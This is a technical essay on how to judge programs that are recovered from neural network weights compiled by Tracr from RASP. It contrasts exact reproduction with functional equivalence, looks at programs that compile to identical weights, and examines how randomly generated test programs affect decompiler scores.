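# Criteria for equivalence in program extraction from neural network weights

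## Programs, compiled networks and the two criteria

Program extraction takes a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, and returns a program that describes the computation. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by their inner workings. Programs are appealing because people already know how to read them, run them and look for mistakes in them. In *Inverse Tracr*, a master's thesis on program extraction, Baker (2023) calls decompilation into code the ultimate way of understanding a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

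A decompiler is any method or model that turns weights into a program, and the program it returns is the recovered program. The recovered program can be judged by exact reproduction, which requires it to match a program known in advance token by token, or by functional equivalence, which requires only the same outputs on the same inputs. The choice of criterion matters a good deal in practice. On one set of 1,000 test programs, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, counted 26% exact reproductions and 73% functionally equivalent programs.

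### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (letters, words or pieces of words) and works on all positions in parallel, layer by layer. Each position has a vector, called the residual stream, that persists through the whole network. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it, so the vector serves as working memory.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head scores every position in the sequence, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax function), and outputs a weighted average of information from those positions. If x holds the vectors of all positions, the weights are A = softmax(x W_QK xᵀ) and the output is A x W_OV. The matrix W_QK determines which positions the head reads from, and W_OV determines what it copies from them.

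The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) computes its output at each position from that position's vector alone. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. With enough width, it can approximate practically any function of that vector.

### RASP and its five operations

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to these parts. A RASP program starts from two sequences, `tokens` and `indices`, which are [h, e, l, l, o] and [0, 1, 2, 3, 4] for the input "hello". It builds everything else from these two sequences, using five operations in the version of the language that matters here.

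| Operation | What it does | Example | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | Applies a yes-or-no test to every pair of positions and returns a grid of 1s and 0s, called a selector | Testing [h, e] against itself for equality gives the rows 1 0 and 0 1 | The weights of an attention head |
| Aggregate | For each row of a selector, averages a sequence over the selected positions | A row 1 1 0 applied to [10, 20, 30] gives 15 | An attention head, together with its Select |
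| SelectorWidth | Counts the 1s in each row of a selector | A row 0 0 1 1 0 gives 2 | An attention head and an MLP |
| Map | Applies a function to each element of one sequence | Adding 1 to [0, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3] | An MLP |
| SequenceMap | Applies a function to two sequences, position by position | [1, 2, 3] plus [4, 5, 6] gives [5, 7, 9] | An MLP |

Select takes a sequence of keys k, a sequence of queries q and a test p, and the entry in row i and column j of its grid is 1 exactly when p(k_j, q_i) holds. Rows therefore belong to the position that is looking, columns to the position it looks at. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot repeat a step at will. (A later language and compiler, *ALTA*, adds loops by compiling to a variant called the Universal Transformer.)

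A program that counts how often each letter of the input occurs, the histogram program, needs two lines:

```
same_tok = Select(tokens, tokens, ==)
hist     = SelectorWidth(same_tok)
```

On "hello" the first line compares every letter with every letter, and the second counts along the rows:

```
      h  e  l  l  o     hist
h     1  0  0  0  0      1
e     0  1  0  0  0      1
l     0  0  1  1  0      2
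l     0  0  1  1  0      2
o     0  0  0  0  1      1
```

The output is [1, 1, 2, 2, 1].

### From the program to the weights

Weiss and colleagues worked out which heads and layers a RASP program needs, but did not produce the weights. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), produces them. It takes a RASP program, called the source program, and returns a transformer that carries it out, called a compiled network. Tracr does this in six steps, and the histogram program is short enough to follow through all of them.

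Tracr first traces the program into a computational graph, where each node is an operation and the links show which result feeds which operation. For the histogram, the graph is a single chain: `tokens` → `same_tok` → `hist`.

Next, Tracr lists the values that each sequence in the graph can take. The lists are finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite and nothing in the program is random. With the vocabulary h, e, l, o and inputs of at most five letters, `tokens` has four possible values and `hist` has five, the numbers 1 to 5. Tracr finds the lists by simple rules, so they include every possible value but sometimes also one the program cannot produce. It needs the lists because it gives a categorical variable one dimension of the residual stream for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension of the current value and 0 in the rest (a "one-hot" encoding). A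 numerical variable gets a single dimension, and its value is the entry in that dimension.

In the third step, Tracr translates each node separately, using a library of hand-built blocks. A Map over categorical values becomes an MLP that works as a lookup table. Tracr merges consecutive elementwise operations into one, so a little of the source program's layout is already lost at this point.

The histogram's two lines become one attention head and one MLP, and the way they count takes some explaining, since a head can only average. Tracr requires every input to start with an extra marker, the beginning-of-sequence token. For each letter, the head gives a score of 1 to all positions with the same letter and also to the marker, and 0 to everything else. Tracr multiplies these scores by 100 before the softmax, which leaves practically no weight on the positions that scored 0. If w letters match,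 the remaining w + 1 positions share the weight equally, 1/(1 + w) each. The quantity the head copies is 1 at the marker and 0 at every letter, so the average it writes is

x = 1/(1 + w).

The MLP then recovers the count as w = 1/x − 1. On "hello", the head outputs 1/2, 1/2, 1/3, 1/3, 1/2, and the MLP turns these into 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

The other three steps assemble the blocks into a network. Tracr first assigns the blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on. It uses heuristics for this, so the network is correct but occasionally deeper than necessary. Tracr then builds the residual stream by giving every variable its own set of dimensions, which no other variable may use anywhere in the network. Up to this point, Tracr works in an intermediate language, Craft, in which each dimension has a readable label. The last step turns the Craft model into ordinary weight matrices.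 Tracr joins parallel heads and parallel MLPs into single layers, splits W_QK and W_OV into the usual query, key, value and output matrices, and, as Baker describes, pads them with zeros to a common shape. A decompiler has to start from these matrices, without the labels.

### Why compiled networks serve as tests

A trained network has no source program to compare a recovered program with, because its weights come from gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error on examples. Researchers could instead use explanations worked out by hand, but these are slow to produce and not always right. Lindner and colleagues cite induction heads, a well-known explanation of how transformers continue repeated patterns. Later work had to amend it even for small networks with only attention layers.

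With a compiled network, the experimenter starts with the program and makes the network from it, so it is clear when the decompiler gives a wrong answer.

Networks compiled by Tracr are unrealistic. Their matrices consist mostly of zeros, with each variable in its own labelled place, whereas Thurnherr and Riesen describe trained weights as dense and unstructured. A decompiler could therefore do well by exploiting patterns specific to Tracr. Baker considered writing a fixed set of rules to run Tracr backwards, but dropped the idea because the rules would be of little use on other networks. Lindner and colleagues themselves advise treating a test on compiled networks as a minimum bar. That seems right, since failing the test counts against a decompiler, but passing it does not show that the decompiler works on trained networks. Trained networks need a different standard, and Huang, Bakalova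 and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, use the network's own predictions.

### The two criteria defined

Let P = (p₁, …, p_m) be the source program and Q = (q₁, …, q_n) the recovered program, each written as a sequence of tokens. Let P(x) be the output of P on input x, and let the domain D be a set of inputs.

- **Exact reproduction:** m = n, and p_i = q_i for every i.
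- **Functional equivalence on D:** P(x) = Q(x) for every x in D.

Exact reproduction implies functional equivalence on every domain, because RASP programs are deterministic and two programs with identical text therefore give the same output on every input.

The converse fails, and the histogram shows why. Instead of counting the positions that hold the same letter, a program can count those that hold a different letter and subtract the result from the length of the input:

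```
diff_tok = Select(tokens, tokens, !=)
others   = SelectorWidth(diff_tok)
all_pos  = Select(tokens, tokens, True)
length   = SelectorWidth(all_pos)
hist     = SequenceMap(length - others)
```

On "hello", `others` is [4, 4, 3, 3, 4] and `length` is 5 everywhere, which gives [1, 1, 2, 2, 1] again. For any letter, each position holds either that letter or a different one, so the two counts always add up to the length and the two programs agree on every input. The second program still fails the standard of exact reproduction by a wide margin, because it has five lines and the source program has two.

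Exact reproduction also depends on a convention for writing programs down. Baker points out that the same program can be written in many forms, which differ in the order of operations and, for some functions, the order of arguments. Unless the experimenter fixes an order, a decompiler can score lower because of a difference that no reader would care about.

Functional equivalence depends on the domain. A program that returns 1 at every position, whatever the input, is functionally equivalent to the histogram program on words without repeated letters, but not on any domain that includes "hello". Equivalence on a domain implies equivalence on any part of it, but not necessarily on a larger domain, so a claim of equivalence means little unless it specifies the inputs it covers. The small histogram network above is easy to check completely because four letters and lengths of one to five give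 only 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 inputs. With 26 letters and lengths up to ten, there are more than 10¹⁴.

### The network's mechanism

Both definitions compare one program with another, without referring to the network's internal states. But people usually want a recovered program because they hope it describes the network's mechanism, meaning the intermediate quantities the network computes and how each causes the next.

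Suppose that Tracr compiles the two-line histogram program and a decompiler returns the five-line one. The recovered program is functionally equivalent to the source program on any domain, but it is wrong as a description of the network. It implies that the network contains a count of differing letters (4 for the "h" of "hello") and a subtraction, when it contains neither. A researcher planning an intervention, meaning a change to an internal state during a run to see the effect on the output, would look for a variable that does not exist.

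Exact reproduction works better as a criterion on compiled networks because Tracr builds the network operation by operation from the source program. The source program therefore describes the network's mechanism, and so does an identical copy. Retraining part of the network removes this guarantee. Lindner and colleagues took a compiled network that sorts numbers and trained a matrix to compress its residual stream into fewer dimensions, with a penalty for departing from the original layer outputs. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original ones (1 would mean that they point in the same direction). The network had apparently switched from a one-hot encoding of each number's target position to a single numerical value. Whether the source program still describes the compressed network depends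 on how much importance one gives to the encoding.

In trained networks the gap can be wider. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on eight tasks for which they had RASP programs, and most reached a test accuracy above 99.5%. They recorded a full match between the network's attention patterns and the program's only for the histogram task with a marker at the start of the input. The network that learned to reverse a sequence scored 99.99%. Its second layer looked just like the program's, but its first layer gave more attention to the last position in the sequence, whereas the program spreads its attention evenly to compute the length.

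There is no agreed test for when a description of this kind is correct, as Sun and Toneva (2026) note in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They illustrate the difficulty with the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 once. They wrote six RASP procedures for this task, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and derived 100 networks from each. All 600 networks reached at least 96% accuracy, so accuracy is almost no help in telling which networks sort and which count.

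## How two programs can differ and still compute the same function

Several cases lie between exact reproduction and functional equivalence. Two programs that compute the same function may have the same lines in a different order, use a different formula in one line, or perform a different computation altogether. If both programs compile to the same network weights, no decompiler can determine from the weights which one was compiled. The conditions in this table get looser from top to bottom.

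| How the two programs compare | Example | Weights compiled by Tracr |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Two copies of the histogram program | Identical |
| Independent lines in another order | Computing `length` before or after `others` | Identical |
| Different expressions that agree on every value Tracr lists | abs(x) and "x if x > 0 else 0", applied to a count | Identical |
| Different expressions that agree on every value that occurs | x and max(x, 1), applied to the histogram | Different |
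| Different computational graphs with the same outputs | The two histogram programs | Different |

### Independent lines in another order

A line in a RASP program has to come after the lines whose results it uses, but otherwise its place is free. In the five-line histogram program, `others` needs `diff_tok`, `length` needs `all_pos`, and the last line needs both counts. The two pairs are independent of each other, so the same program can also look like this:

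```
all_pos  = Select(tokens, tokens, True)
diff_tok = Select(tokens, tokens, !=)
length   = SelectorWidth(all_pos)
others   = SelectorWidth(diff_tok)
hist     = SequenceMap(length - others)
```

The first four lines have 4! = 24 possible orders, and each of the two pairs halves that number, leaving six valid orders.

All six versions have the same computational graph. Tracr builds this graph by starting at the output and working back through the inputs of each operation, so the network doesn't depend on the order of the lines or on lines that don't contribute to the output. Renaming a variable may shuffle the rows and columns of the matrices, because Tracr sorts the dimensions of the residual stream by their labels, but the computation stays the same.

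Baker deals with this by giving every graph a single official order. Lines are sorted by depth, which is an operation's distance from `tokens` and `indices` in the graph, and then alphabetically. In the example, both Selects come first, then both SelectorWidths. A purely alphabetical order would also be unique, but one wrong operation could then move its line and make correct lines look wrong. The alternative to a fixed order is to try every pairing of lines between two programs and keep the best one, but two 15-line programs have 15! pairings, more than a trillion. The decompiler has to learn the official order, and Baker found no ordering mistakes in the outputs he looked at.

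### Different expressions that agree on the values they receive

Thurnherr and Riesen, who trained a decompiler on random programs, show a source program and a recovered program that differ in a single function. One applies abs(x) and the other applies "x if x > 0 else 0", which replaces negative numbers with 0. These functions disagree only on negative numbers, and x here is the output of a SelectorWidth, which is a count and so never negative. The two programs therefore compute the same function.

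| x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abs(x) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| x if x > 0 else 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The two programs are therefore functionally equivalent, and they also compile to identical weights. Tracr uses a Map's function only to fill in its lookup table, by applying the function to each value on the list for its input. For a SelectorWidth, the list runs from 0 to the maximum input length, so it is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 if inputs have at most five letters. Both functions return all six numbers unchanged, so the two programs have the same list of possible outputs, the same dimensions in the residual stream and the same table. This also holds for numerical variables, because Tracr then builds an approximation around the same known input values, as Lindner and colleagues describe.

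So the network contains no information about which of the two formulas the original program used. A decompiler that returns the other formula fails exact reproduction, although it had no evidence for choosing between them. Thurnherr and Riesen mention that different programs might compile to the same weights because the networks have a small input space, and their own example appears to be such a case.

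The same two functions would be distinguishable elsewhere in a program. If they were applied to `indices` − 3, their inputs would be −3, −2, −1, 0 and 1. The absolute value would return 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, and the other function would return 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. Whether two expressions are interchangeable therefore depends on the operations that come before them.

Select behaves the same way, because Tracr applies Select's test only to pairs of listed values. If one sequence holds counts and the other holds 0 at every position, the tests "count ≥ 0" and "True" produce the same attention head.

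Tracr also merges consecutive Maps, which erases a difference in the number of lines. These two programs compile to the same weights, as long as nothing else uses `double`:

```
double = Map(2 * x, hist)              result = Map(2 * x + 1, hist)
result = Map(x + 1, double)
```

Baker reports a decompiler output with one Map where the source program had two in a row, and counts Maps among the hardest operations to recover. If Tracr had merged the two Maps, the weights contained only one to recover. Tracr may put parallel Maps in the same MLP layer, but each writes to its own dimensions, so the weights still contain both and missing one is an error.

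Two expressions can also agree on every value that occurs and still produce different weights, because Tracr's lists of possible values sometimes include values that never occur. The histogram never gives 0, since every letter matches at least itself, but Tracr lists 0 as a possible value. Suppose one program applies a Map that returns x to the histogram, and another applies a Map that returns max(x, 1). The Maps agree on 1 to 5, so the programs have the same outputs on every input. But the first Map's table sends 0 to 0 and the second's sends it to 1, so the second Map has only five possible outputs instead of six. A decompiler could in principle detect this difference from the weights, but nobody could find it by running the network on inputs.

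The maximum input length can also hide a difference between programs. If inputs have at most five letters, a Map that returns x and one that returns min(x, 5) have the same table when applied to the histogram. The programs would return 6 and 5 on "llllll", but the compiled network does not accept six letters. Identical weights therefore guarantee functional equivalence only on the inputs for which Tracr compiled the network.

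Extracting a dictionary instead of a formula could avoid much of this ambiguity. Baker describes a rule-based approach that reads a compiled Map back as a dictionary, such as {0: 0, 1: 1, …, 5: 5}, and treats the test inside a Select similarly. A dictionary is harder to read than abs(x) and becomes very long for a large vocabulary, but it records what the network contains without adding a guess about what the programmer wrote.

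### Different graphs with the same outputs

No expression in one histogram program corresponds to an expression in the other, and the compiled networks differ throughout. The following numbers are for the vocabulary h, e, l, o and inputs of at most five letters, with every variable stored as categorical.

| | Counting equal letters | Length minus unequal letters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 1 | 2 |
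| Layers (attention and MLP) | 2 | 4, of which one does nothing |
| Dimensions for the final result | 6 | 11 |
| Head outputs at the "h" of "hello" | 1/2 | 1/5 and 1/6 |

The first network needs one head and one MLP. The second needs two heads, one for each count, which can run in parallel, and then another MLP for the subtraction. Because Tracr's networks alternate between attention and MLP layers, there is an idle attention layer between the MLPs.

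The 11 dimensions come from the subtraction. Tracr lists 0 to 5 as the possible values of each count and takes every difference between the two lists, which gives −5 to 5, although only differences of 1 to 5 occur. The MLP that subtracts has a hidden unit for each pair of values, 6 × 6 = 36, and is followed by a lookup table.

The heads also attend to different positions. At the "h" of "hello", the head in the first network attends only to the beginning-of-sequence marker and the "h", which leads to a count of 1. In the second network, one head attends to the marker and the four other letters and outputs 1/5, which leads to a count of 4. The other head attends to the marker and all five letters and outputs 1/6, which leads to a count of 5. The last MLP then computes 5 − 4 = 1.

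The two networks have different numbers of heads, so their weights must differ. A decompiler that returns the five-line program for the first network has therefore made a mistake it could have avoided by examining the weights. Intervening on one of the counts would also expose the mistake.

Neither functional equivalence nor exact reproduction can distinguish this mistake from the harmless choice between abs(x) and the conditional, because functional equivalence allows both and exact reproduction rules out both.

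### The ceiling on exact reproduction

If several source programs compile to the same weights, even a perfect decompiler will sometimes return the wrong one. How often this happens depends on the way the experimenter draws the test programs.

Let P be a source program drawn at random, and let w be the weights that Tracr produces from it. The decompiler sees only w and returns a program d(w). Given w, its chance of being right is the probability that the source was d(w), which is at most the probability of the likeliest source. Averaging over all weights gives

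expected exact reproduction = Σ_w Pr(w) · Pr(P = d(w) | w) ≤ Σ_w Pr(w) · max_p Pr(P = p | w).

The right-hand side is an upper bound, which a decompiler reaches by always returning the most likely source program for the weights it receives. Choosing at random cannot do better, because a random answer's chance of being correct is an average of the individual programs' chances, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it.

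Suppose the test set contains only two programs, one with abs(x) and one with "x if x > 0 else 0", both applied to a count and both equally likely. They compile to the same weights w, so no method that sees only w can be expected to identify the original program more than 50% of the time. Under functional equivalence, either answer scores 100%, because any program that compiles to w computes what the network computes on the network's domain.

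The highest achievable expected score is higher when the sources are not equally likely. With a 70:30 split, always returning the more likely program scores 70% on average. A decompiler that returns each program as often as it occurs averages only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, so the score can depend on how the decompiler chooses an answer, even when it has the exact probabilities.

Ambiguities in the same program multiply. If three lines each allow two equally likely expressions, independently of each other, eight programs share the same weights, and a decompiler can expect to recover the original program at most 1/8 of the time. For the longer histogram program, this ceiling would be 1/6 if all six line orders were equally likely and the experimenter had not fixed one. Ambiguity lowers token accuracy, the share of program tokens that are correct, much less. If one token in a 20-token program has two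 equally likely options, a decompiler can expect to get 97.5% of tokens right but only 50% of whole programs.

If a share s of the test programs each have exactly one equally likely alternative with the same weights, and the rest have none, the expected exact-match accuracy can be at most 1 − s/2.

For real test sets, s is hard to determine. Thurnherr and Riesen ran 10,000 of their programs on 1,000 inputs each. About 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program, but only about 5% had the same text as another. Programs with the same weights always give the same outputs, so at most about 60% of the sample can share weights with another program in it. The true share could be far lower, because many of these programs may, like the two histograms, have the same outputs but different networks.

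This makes the gap between their 26% exact reproductions and 73% functionally equivalent programs hard to interpret. Some of the programs that are equivalent but not exact differ from the source in ways that no decompiler could have recovered, and others may describe a different computation. Compiling each recovered program with Tracr and comparing its weights with the original ones, ignoring the order of dimensions, could separate the two groups. I expect this comparison to be more informative than either percentage, and it takes little extra work once the programs exist.

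### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists faced a similar problem when they compared computer models with human thinking. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Zenon Pylyshyn calls two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same input-output function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. A pocket calculator and a child doing long division may be weakly equivalent, but the calculator's circuit doesn't explain how the child divides.

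Weak equivalence is another name for functional equivalence. Strong equivalence is closer to what people want from a decompiler, but it does not require exact reproduction. Exact reproduction is too strict, because someone asking for the same algorithm would accept independent lines in a different order, and probably abs(x) in place of the conditional. They would not accept one histogram program in place of the other, which functional equivalence allows, so that criterion is too lenient.

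Pylyshyn's definition also requires a fixed set of basic operations, since otherwise it is unclear what counts as a step. For compiled networks, the operations of RASP are a natural choice because Tracr builds the network from them, but a trained network comes with no such list. Timing, which psychologists use as evidence about human algorithms, does not help much either, because a standard transformer runs all its layers whatever the input.

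Andreas Blass, Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich argue in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (2009) that no equivalence relation between programs gives a general rule for when two of them express the same algorithm. This goes against the usual view that an algorithm is what a group of equivalent programs have in common. The abs example shows part of the difficulty, since the two formulas are the same for someone studying the compiled network but not for a programmer who wants to reuse the line on negative numbers.

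For compiled networks, a workable criterion is that two programs are equivalent if they compile to the same weights. This is precise and ignores only the differences that don't appear in the network. But it depends on the compiler, since a version of Tracr that kept consecutive Maps separate would distinguish programs that the current version compiles to the same weights.

### When equivalence can be decided

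No algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs in a general-purpose language are functionally equivalent. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which covers every non-trivial property of the function a program computes. It can also be shown directly. For any program M, one can write a new program that runs M and then outputs 0. The new program is equivalent to one that always outputs 0 exactly when M eventually stops. An algorithm for equivalence would therefore also decide whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

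The argument does not apply to RASP programs with a finite vocabulary and bounded input length. These programs always halt and have finitely many possible inputs, so one can check equivalence by running both programs on every input, as with the 1,364 inputs of the small histogram network. Equivalence remains decidable as the length bound grows, but each added position multiplies the number of inputs by roughly the vocabulary size, so exhaustive checking soon becomes impractical.

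Equivalence can sometimes be decided without testing every input. Identical weights establish equivalence over the network's whole domain without any tests, but different weights neither establish nor refute it. A single input with different outputs refutes equivalence. Sometimes equivalence can also be proved, as for the two histograms, where the proof covers every vocabulary and every length.

When input length is unlimited, whether equivalence is decidable depends on the version of RASP or the kind of transformer. Andy Yang, David Chiang and Dana Angluin (2024), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, study B-RASP, a version in which all values are true or false. For every B-RASP program, there is a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states) that recognises the same set of strings. A standard procedure can check whether two finite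 automata are equivalent, so equivalence of B-RASP programs is decidable for inputs of any length.

Equivalence is undecidable for some more powerful models. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange, 2025) proves that no algorithm can decide whether an idealised transformer, of the kind theorists commonly study, accepts any input at all. An algorithm for equivalence would decide this, because a transformer accepts nothing exactly if it is equivalent to one that rejects everything. For transformers that use fixed-precision numbers, as real ones do, an algorithm can decide whether any input is accepted, but the time needed can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

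## How random test programs are made and what they compute

Baker's decompiler and Thurnherr and Riesen's are both neural networks, trained on pairs that consist of a program and the weights Tracr compiles from it. Baker started with 300,000 pairs and increased the number to 900,000 after finding that the decompiler did much better on its training programs than on new ones. Thurnherr and Riesen used about 533,000. Writing that many RASP programs by hand is impractical, so both projects generated them at random. The test programs come from the same generators, so a decompiler's score depends on what these generators tend to produce.

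### A pool of available inputs

Thurnherr and Riesen's generator keeps a pool of variables that the next line of the program may use. At the start, the pool contains only `tokens` and `indices`. To add a line, the generator draws one of the five RASP operations, with probabilities based on how often each occurs in a collection of hand-written programs. It fills the operation's inputs with random variables of the right type from the pool, and takes functions and tests such as `x + 1` or `==` from separate lists. If the pool has nothing suitable, it draws another operation, and if no operation fits, it starts writing the program over. Each line's result goes into the pool as a new variable.

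This procedure alone would never narrow the pool to a single output, so the generator works in two phases. In phase 0, variables stay in the pool after use, and the pool grows with every line. Phase 1 begins once the number of new variables exceeds a set limit, and variables then leave the pool when a line uses them. Several operations take two variables and return one, so the pool shrinks until it contains only the program's output. The following made-up example has numbers as tokens and a limit of one new variable.

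| Line | Phase | Pool afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| v1 = Select(tokens, tokens, ==) | 0 | tokens, indices, v1 |
| v2 = Map(x + 1, indices) | 0 | tokens, indices, v1, v2 |
| v3 = SelectorWidth(v1) | 1 | tokens, indices, v2, v3 |
| v4 = Select(tokens, indices, <) | 1 | v2, v3, v4 |
| v5 = SelectorWidth(v4) | 1 | v2, v3, v5 |
| v6 = SequenceMap(v3 − v2) | 1 | v5, v6 |
| v7 = SequenceMap(v5 + v6) | 1 | v7 |

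This program returns [1, 0, 2] for the input [1, 0, 1]. At each position, it counts the tokens equal to the current one, subtracts the position number plus one, and adds the number of tokens smaller than the position number. The program is valid but has no obvious use.

A variable can leave the pool only if some line uses it, so every line feeds into the output and every program refers to both `tokens` and `indices`. The two histogram programs from earlier use only `tokens`, so this generator could not produce them, though it could produce other programs that compute a histogram.

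### Sampling first and pruning afterwards

Baker's generator writes a fixed number of lines, then cleans up the program. Each line applies a randomly chosen operation to randomly chosen variables of matching types, and it can use any variable defined earlier.

The generator favours later variables when sampling, because many lines would go unused if it chose uniformly. The sampling weights follow the rule w_n = 2w_{n−1} − w_{n−2} + 1. If the first two weights are 1 and 2, the next three are 4, 7 and 11, so the newest of five variables has a chance of 11/25 = 44%, compared with 20% under a uniform choice. This produces longer chains of lines that build on each other.

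The generator then takes the variable at the end of the longest chain as the output and deletes every line that doesn't contribute to it. Without this step, the decompiler would have to recover lines that don't affect the weights. Pruning makes programs about 30% shorter on average than the length Baker asked for, and the generator discards those that end up too short.

### Which programs survive

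Both projects discard a good part of what they generate, mostly because of Tracr's limitations. Thurnherr and Riesen describe four reasons for rejecting a program:

- Tracr returns an error, which can happen even with valid RASP programs.
- The program has more than two SequenceMaps, which can make compilation take minutes instead of less than a second.
- The program has more than 15 lines.
- An Aggregate averages a non-categorical sequence over more than one selected position, which Tracr does not compile correctly.

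The programs in their dataset have between 5 and 12 lines. Baker limits compilation time instead of SequenceMaps. Compiling a 30-line program took 0.2 seconds on average, but some programs took up to 15 seconds and others never finished. Baker stops a compilation once it has taken longer than 60% of the previous ones, which removes roughly the slowest 40% of programs.

These filters are sensible for getting a large dataset quickly, but they change what a score means. The limit of two SequenceMaps rules out any program that must combine sequences position by position more than twice. Programs whose variables take many different values probably exceed the time limit more often. For example, a SequenceMap of two categorical variables with 100 values each needs 10,000 hidden units, one for each pair. The remaining programs have fewer possible intermediate values, so two of them are more likely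 to compute the same function.

### What the programs compute

Baker reports that random programs frequently return the same value for every possible input, especially when they are long. One of the two sample programs in the thesis has eight lines, and the only line that uses `tokens` subtracts `tokens` from itself. The result is 0 at every position, so two inputs of the same length always get the same output. The compiled network still has two attention heads and performs four Map or SequenceMap operations.

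If a variable x ranges from 1 to 5, the test x < 6 is always true, and everything computed from that result alone is constant too. Baker's generator draws constants from the same range as the program's inputs to make such tests less common, but it doesn't track how the range changes from line to line. After a Map that adds 3, the values run from 4 to 8, so x < 6 can be true or false, but x < 3 is always false. Baker suggests tracking the range of every variable in future work.

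Baker does not consider constant outputs much of a problem, because the thesis scores decompilers on the program's lines, not its outputs. That seems right for exact reproduction, since a network with a constant output still contains all the operations of its source program, and a decompiler has to find each of them. But constant outputs are a serious problem for functional equivalence, because a one-line program that returns the right constant would count as correct.

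The constant programs also caused a problem when Baker trained compressed versions of the compiled networks, because a compressed network can match a constant output perfectly without carrying out the original computation. Baker therefore required both more than 90% agreement on outputs and a low training loss, which measures how closely the internal layer outputs match.

Random programs also often compute the same function as each other. In the sample of 10,000 that Thurnherr and Riesen checked, about 60% shared their outputs with another program and about 5% shared their text. (The 60% may be slightly too high, since a limited number of test inputs can miss a difference.)

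Both figures depend on the size of the sample. Let q_i be the frequency of function i, meaning the probability that a random program computes it. In a sample of N programs, the expected share with at least one partner is

Σ_i q_i · [1 − (1 − q_i)^(N−1)],

which increases with N. Among the 533,000 training programs, the chance of finding a partner is therefore higher than among 10,000. For the 1,000 test programs, this means that at least about 60% should compute a function that also occurs in the training data, and at least about 5% should appear there word for word. Removing the overlap would prevent this, but Thurnherr and Riesen describe no such step.

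### What guessing would score

If some functions are very common, a decompiler can get a good functional score without looking at the weights. Two simple baselines show how good:

- **Always guessing the commonest function.** The guess is right whenever the source program computes that function, so the expected score is max q_i.
- **Answering with a random program.** If the generator draws the answer independently of the source program, both compute function i with probability q_i². The expected score is Σ q_i².

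The second score can never exceed the first, because Σ q_i² ≤ max q_i · Σ q_i = max q_i.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 test programs return 0 for every input, 100 return the length of the input, 50 return the input unchanged, and the other 650 all compute different functions. Always answering "0 for every input" scores 20%. Answering with the function of a randomly chosen test program scores 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.05² + 650 × 0.001², or about 5.3%, on average.

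A slightly more informed guess would use the network's size but not its weights. Suppose half the networks are small and half are large, 35% of the small ones return 0 everywhere, and 19% of the large ones return the length. If these are the most common functions in their groups, guessing 0 for every small network and the length for every large one scores (35% + 19%)/2 = 27%.

Neither Baker nor Thurnherr and Riesen report a baseline of this kind, and the 60% figure doesn't determine one. It gives the share of programs with a partner, but not how many programs share each function. The two extreme cases for their sample of 10,000 are far apart:

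| How 6,000 programs could share functions | Always guessing the commonest | Random program |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 pairs, each with its own function | 0.02% | 0.016% |
| All 6,000 compute one function | 60% | 36% |

Thurnherr and Riesen report 73% functional equivalence, which is more than guessing one function every time could achieve even in the worst case. But the margin could be anywhere from 13 to almost 73 percentage points. They could settle this by publishing how often the most common function occurs, which they could compute from the outputs they already have. Guessing is much less of a concern for exact reproduction. Only about 5% of the programs had a textual duplicate, so guessing the same program text every time would be right at most about 5% of the time.

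Another solution is to build the test set so that guessing rarely works. Ghanem and Finkbeiner (2026), in *The Shape of a Program*, do this for a related task, in which a neural network recovers a RASP program from records of its inputs and outputs instead of from weights. They keep one program for each distinct function and leave out constant functions, with 5,816 programs for training and 2,500 for testing. Any fixed guess can then match at most one of the 2,500 test programs (0.04%), and a program copied from the training set matches none, because no function appears in both sets.

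The drawback is a much smaller and simpler population. Each program in their set is a single operation or a combination of two, whereas Thurnherr and Riesen's programs have at least five lines. Keeping one program per function also gives rare functions the same weight as common ones, so the score no longer measures performance on a generator's typical output. This is probably an advantage for judging a decompiler, since nobody is particularly interested in the programs a generator happens to produce most often.

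### Programs written for a purpose

Removing duplicates doesn't make random programs resemble the ones people write. Research on program synthesis suggests this could be a problem. Program synthesis systems write programs to match a specification, often a set of example inputs and outputs, and many learn from randomly generated data. Suh and Timen (2020), in *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis*, found that several leading systems did poorly on data distributed differently from their random training examples. *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis* (2019) proposes choosing features by hand, such as the number of parentheses in an expression, and controlling how they are distributed in the training data. This improved accuracy on other distributions but slightly reduced it on the original one. A good score on programs from the generator used in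 training may therefore be weak evidence that a system will do well on different programs.

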